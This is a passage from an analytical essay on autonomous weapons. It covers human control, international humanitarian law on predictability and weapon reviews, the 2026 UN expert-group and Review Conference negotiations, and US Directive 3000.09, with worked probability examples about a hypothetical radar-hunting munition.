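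A required level is also a poor measure of the quality of the decision. An operator who chooses from a list of software suggestions is at level 2, but automation bias could still make the choice nearly automatic.

### Control through prior limits

Boulanin and colleagues put more weight on decisions that people make before launch. They divide control into limits on the weapon (its targets, area, duration and effects), control of the environment (such as keeping civilians out), and supervision during use. Together these should give the user reasonable certainty about the effects of an attack. They consider supervision necessary in most foreseeable combat, but in most situations they would not accept it as the only safeguard.

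In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen offers a theoretical reason to trust this approach. He argues that no weapon has unlimited autonomy. People program even a loitering munition's search area and target types, and these bounds make meaningful human control possible. This is a useful point, but a bound can be too loose to give much control. If people set the limit at "any vehicle within 500 kilometres", they could predict almost nothing from it about who might die.

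Prior limits are especially useful when communications fail, because the weapon can enforce them without a link. But people set these limits using what they knew at launch, and the situation may change. Suppose civilians come close to a particular radar on average once every four hours, at random times. The chance that some arrive during a two-hour flight is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. During a ten-minute flight it is about 4 per cent. With a working link, an operator might see them and veto the attack, but a weapon whose link was jammed would carry on within limits that no longer suit the situation.

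Shorter flights reduce this risk more dependably than relying on an operator to watch the screen, but the weapon also finds fewer targets. Keeping people out of the area can also fail. Boulanin and colleagues point out that fences and warning signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

### Meaningful human command

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, which would shift attention from control during an operation to command beforehand. A directive would record what the weapon may do in stated circumstances and who is accountable for it. It would resemble an advance care directive, which tells doctors what to do if a patient can no longer decide.

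The proposal is for operations whose pace does not suit human thought. Some weapons act too fast for anyone to follow, some patrol for weeks while nothing happens, and a swarm does too many things at once. Commanders would rehearse such missions in simulation, with the fast ones slowed down and the slow ones sped up, and work through each decision with experts before they sign. For the radar hunter, they might watch 50 simulated missions, discover that they disagree about whether to attack a radar beside a busy road, and settle the question without a 15-second deadline.

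The medical analogy is weakest where the stakes are highest, because a patient accepts risks to their own body while the people near a radar have not accepted any risk. A doctor reading a patient's directive can also ask what the patient would have wanted in a situation it does not mention, whereas a weapon without a communications link is controlled only by its software. Devitt acknowledges that it remains an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet the ethical and legal concerns.

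A directive can specify what the weapon should do if communications fail, for example attack only radars on a list that the commander approved before launch, and otherwise return. The weapon can follow that instruction if it can determine its position and the time. An instruction such as "do not attack if civilians have arrived" would be much less dependable because it relies on fallible detection, as does a monitor's rule about people.

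## Legal and policy requirements for predictability and human control

A commander's directive, like any limit set before launch, is only as reliable as the prediction of the weapon's behavior on which it is based. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires anyone who plans an attack to predict its effects. It has no special rules for weapons that learn, and states disagree about whether the general rules are enough.

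### Why the law requires foreseeable effects

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, which include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts versions of these rules as binding.

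Proportionality requires a commander to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, which is impossible with no idea of what a weapon will hit. Courts judge commanders by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time, not by how many people died. The rules on distinction and precautions also require foresight, because nobody can direct a weapon at a military objective, or choose the less harmful of two weapons, without some idea of what those weapons would strike. Additional Protocol I also forbids attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

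The law does not require certainty. Suppose half of a howitzer's shells land within 100 metres of the aiming point. Nobody can predict where the next shell will fall, but under the usual statistical model only about one in 500 (1 ÷ 2⁹) lands more than 300 metres away, so the gunners can estimate the danger to a house at that distance.

The radar hunter's errors could be acceptable in the same way if they were rare enough and the commander knew how rare they were in that place. In the earlier example, 83 per cent of its alerts were correct in the desert, but only 32 per cent were correct near the town. A commander who knew the 32 per cent figure could hardly claim to have verified the targets there. But a commander who knew only the identifier's average test score, which was slightly higher near the town, might launch in good faith and hit mostly the wrong objects.

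Launching an autonomous weapon also combines many decisions into one. A commander who sends ten munitions over 40 square kilometres makes one legal judgement for all the attacks, on objects that nobody has seen yet. One judgement can cover several strikes, within limits. For example, the protocol forbids bombarding a town by treating several clearly separate military objectives in it as a single target. But it does not specify how large an area or how long a flight one judgement may cover.

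The duty to call off an unlawful attack is even harder to fulfil. If the munition has no radio link, nobody can call off the attack after launch, so planners have to allow in advance for whatever might change. According to UNODA, UNIDIR has written a field manual that works through such problems in realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air.

### Legal reviews of weapons that learn

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers usually begin with treaties that ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether people can aim it and limit its effects. They can approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

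Legal reviewers of a bomb mostly examine physical effects such as accuracy and blast, and leave the choice of target to the people who drop it. A radar-hunting weapon makes part of that choice itself, so reviewers have to assess how well it distinguishes radars from other objects in each setting where the armed force plans to use it. The legal review therefore depends partly on test results.

A useful certificate would specify the approved version of the model, the terrain, the lighting and the largest search area, and give the error rate that the trials support in each condition. One that only called the weapon "lawful against radars" would be of little use. Establishing these error rates is expensive because showing that a rate is below even 1 per cent takes about 300 independent trials without a failure in each condition.

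States also disagree about which modifications need a new review. On 2 September 2026 the United States proposed reviewing changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used" (United Nations transcript). Britain preferred to review changes with a "material impact" on the weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects, because reviewers already use materiality (United Nations transcript of the later session). Under the American criterion, somebody has to judge a change's legal effect before deciding whether to review it. Engineers could apply the British criterion more easily, by comparing test results from before and after the change.

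Each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret. At the same session, Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. Governments have begun to compare methods, and *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting that Australia convened on the subject. Sharing methods is useful, but it does not let outsiders check whether a particular review was sound.

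Lawyers who first see a weapon when it is finished can restrict or reject it, but they can no longer ask for different training data. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has therefore urged states to use procurement to implement their legal obligations, since that is when states specify how people and machines will work together.

### What survived in the September 2026 report

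The UN's expert group spent three years on a "set of elements" that could go into a future agreement. Many states favoured a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The group works by consensus among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so any party can block a text.

Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states agreed on a set of elements at all. Human Rights Watch considers the report significantly watered down but a sufficient basis for negotiations.

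The table compares the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the July 2026 draft as the ICRC and delegates described it, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The last column relies on the Chair's summary to a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week, Türkiye's statement before adoption, and accounts by Human Rights Watch and 한겨레21.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final report |
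|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of an attack | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | The same ban, in paragraph 32 | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with four practical measures | Control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them |
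| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | None of the four | All four, in paragraph 39(c) | None of the four |
| Legal reviews | New weapons and significant modifications | Both | New weapons; 한겨레21 reports that the provision on modifications was dropped |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Kept | No reference to either |

Neither the Chair nor Human Rights Watch lists the ban in the first row among the surviving elements, although Human Rights Watch records restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The United States had told the group that the ban was unclear and duplicated other paragraphs. The July wording cannot safely be cited as agreed. The difference matters because a state might use testing and training to meet a requirement to understand effects, whereas the ban would have forbidden a particular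 launch.

The requirement for a human role survived most clearly, but it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Before adoption, Türkiye stated that the wording creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control (United Nations transcript). Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes.

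#### How the four terms disappeared

Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft called for a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and also required traceability and explainability. Britain described traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's development, its data and the logic behind its outputs. Explainability means that people can get an understandable explanation of those outputs.

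Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the paragraph, during the debate on 2 September. The draft called for people to judge in advance whether an attack would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do so only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). The draft also required investigations and individual accountability, which Pakistan considered impossible unless designers have built in traceability and explainability.

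By then, the Chair's suggestions from early August had removed "adequately" as ambiguous and extended predictability to the weapon's effects, which seems to have widened the opposition. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system. Australia, Singapore and Britain also asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The request was sensible because a frozen model that errs on 2 per cent of objects is not perfectly predictable, but people may still foresee its effects well enough to use it lawfully in some places.

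Other objections were more fundamental. Russia said that it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, and that it could not easily accept them without definitions, which it offered to help write. The United States reported "serious concerns" and proposed keeping only reliability, which testing would assess. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability and reliability as aims but warned against treating terms without agreed definitions as absolute technical requirements. But Ukraine, which was at war and had strong reason to avoid impractical rules, supported keeping predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense".

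A revised draft on 3 September still contained the four terms and explained more fully what each required. Switzerland warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package (United Nations transcript). The report the group adopted contained none of the four terms. The group officially adopted it on 4 September, but delegates had stopped the clock, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

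The deletion left developers without an agreed list of qualities to design for and buyers without one to test against. It removed no existing legal duty, because the July draft was not binding and humanitarian law still requires people to forecast an attack's effects. For weapons with learning components, losing the references to design and development may matter even more. Developers choose an identifier's training data long before a commander uses it, so the commander can make it more predictable only by restricting its use.

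### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group had recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Support for a treaty was growing. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' count had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In a statement on 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control.

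Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Friday afternoon, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand. Overnight, the proposal became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

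At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions". Jurist attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from Russia and the United States. Foulkes (2026) reports in *Killer robots* that humanitarian groups warn military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

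The November decision leaves the legal status of the "instrument" open and requires consensus at each step. States could still agree on a binding protocol, but any party can prevent one. These are greater weaknesses than the word "elaborate", which the UN General Assembly also used in 2019 when it set up a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime. That committee produced a treaty.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty in another forum, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could include a strict predictability rule, but Russia and the United States, which have joined neither of those treaties, would probably not join. A strict rule without major military powers would not directly constrain their armed forces, but it might still influence those states by making some weapons harder to sell or defend publicly.

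### American policy

In the United States, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 already requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a single level, because what suits a ship's defensive gun may not suit a drone over a town. Testing must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, which is close to a predictability requirement. The directive also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, which include traceability and reliability.

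The United States therefore requires in its own policy some of the qualities it would not accept in the UN text. The two positions are compatible because a government can amend or waive its own policy but not a treaty.

Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons, including supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks. The Phalanx gun would not need these approvals, but the radar hunter would. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

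Congress could make parts of the directive harder to change by writing them into law. The Senate committee's 2026 defence bill would require the Pentagon's test office to ensure that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", according to Arms Control Today. The directive already uses that phrase, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The committee has approved the provision, but for it to become law, both chambers would have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. Even then, the provision would achieve little if the test office had too few people to carry it out.

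### Existing law or a specific ban

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It accepts that humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, but argues in its August 2026 working paper that the July draft's paragraphs on effects and predictability would put that prohibition into practice. A developer could also apply a specific ban before production, by asking whether anyone can forecast what the weapon will do, whereas under the general rules people usually argue about a particular attack after it has happened.

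The United States, Russia and Türkiye prefer to rely on existing law. The United States argues that a new ban would duplicate existing prohibitions and that several draft paragraphs misstated them. If two rules cover the same conduct in different words, lawyers may conclude that the second means something more. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects the weapons to reduce harm. Türkiye opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also objected to a paragraph against making or acquiring unlawful weapons, because humanitarian law mainly governs how people use weapons, and bans on production come from separate treaties. The Chair removed that paragraph on 3 September.

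The United States is partly right that a ban on attacks with unforeseeable effects would duplicate existing law. The law already forbids attacks whose effects people cannot limit, and nobody can judge proportionality without anticipating an attack's effects. The ban would therefore prohibit few attacks that are clearly lawful now, which also weakens the argument that it would be a heavy burden. Its main effect would be to require states to be able to show that they had a basis for their forecasts.

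Existing law is also less clear about who is responsible for a mistake. Türkiye told the group that it remains unsettled how individual criminal responsibility applies when a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention, so it asked for softer language on accountability. The Chair replied that the draft included traceability, predictability and reliability because of this difficulty.

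### Whether predictability is a workable legal test

Critics have some reason to call predictability vague. Britain noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, though engineers use them widely. Predictability can refer to a component's output, a weapon's route or the harm it causes. A forecast can also be too imprecise to be useful. The forecast "it will attack something in this area" might be correct every time, but a commander would learn nothing from it about civilian deaths.

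However, humanitarian law already uses imprecise terms. No treaty gives a number for "excessive" harm or a full list of "feasible" precautions. Australia's suggestion would make the test more precise, because a weapon would have to be predictable enough to inform the human judgement that the law requires.

A defence ministry could also measure predictability directly. Before each of 100 exercises, commanders could forecast which kinds of object the radar hunter would attack, how many attacks it would make and how likely it was to hit something civilian. Testers would compare the forecasts with the results. If commanders put the chance of hitting something civilian at 5 per cent and it happened in 20 of the 100 exercises, they did not understand the weapon well enough to use it in those conditions. This method would assess the commanders and the weapon together, as a legal assessment does.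 It would not show how the weapon would behave against an enemy's new countermeasure, so the forecasts would need regular checking.

Another criticism is that a predictability rule would not prevent the worst outcomes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned for years that a small group could launch huge numbers of cheap weapons that hunt people, because no operator has to guide each one. Such weapons could be highly predictable, and a government that sent thousands of them to kill everyone in a district would foresee the result. The attack would be a crime under existing law, but a predictability rule would not have stopped anyone from building the weapons. Two countries' drones could also start a fight at a ceasefire line even if each side's drones followed simple rules that their own commanders fully understood.

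The ICRC's working paper proposes further rules banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. One reason is foreseeability. A tank usually remains a military objective, but a soldier gains protection by surrendering or being wounded, which can happen in seconds and may be hard for a sensor to recognise. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and police forces would acquire such weapons. The July draft included neither rule. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a 3 December post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, again argued for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

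The criticism is therefore strong against predictability as the only test, but few supporters of a predictability rule propose that. Such a rule addresses accidents and recklessness, while limits on targets, production and transfer are better suited to preventing deliberate massacres and the spread of the weapons.

### Whether weapons could comply better without human approval

Some people argue that requiring a person to approve each attack could reduce compliance with the laws of war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might follow these laws better than soldiers, partly because they need not protect themselves and do not act from fear or anger. Russia told the UN preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of using force. A learning component could also improve with each version, and a tired operator with three seconds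 per decision might only delay the attack.

The example set near the town uses the same identifiers and operators as before, and it shows when this argument works. The better identifier wrongly flags a tenth as many objects as the original, and the attentive operator rejects four times as many false alarms as the operator with automation bias.

| | No operator | Operator with automation bias | Attentive operator |
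|---|---|---|---|
| Original identifier: attacks on real radars | 32% | 36% | 69% |
| Better identifier: attacks on real radars | 83% | 85% | 96% |

The better identifier performs better on its own than the original does with an attentive operator, so a law that required human approval but set no standard for the machine's quality could permit the worse weapon. An attentive operator would still cut the share of wrong attacks with the better identifier from 17 to 4 per cent. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the remaining false alarms could be the ones that also fool people. Approval also has drawbacks, since the operator in this example rejects one real radar in 20 and needs a working radio link.

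Supporters of autonomy can also point out that a weapon may detect changes that occur after a person has approved the attack. An automatic check for civilians would be most useful when that approval was given long before the attack. In the earlier example, the chance of civilians coming near a radar was 39 per cent over a two-hour flight, but it is only about 0.1 per cent over the last 20 seconds of an attack. Designers could let a weapon call off an attack without letting it start one.

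The case for letting a weapon attack without human approval is strongest where a person cannot respond in time, as in missile defence, or where jamming cuts the link and the area contains almost no civilians. This case depends on evidence that the weapon makes fewer unlawful attacks than a person would in the same conditions, and no public trial has compared the two with real weapons in combat. A state that makes this argument therefore needs good test results and reliable forecasts at least as much as one that requires human approval.
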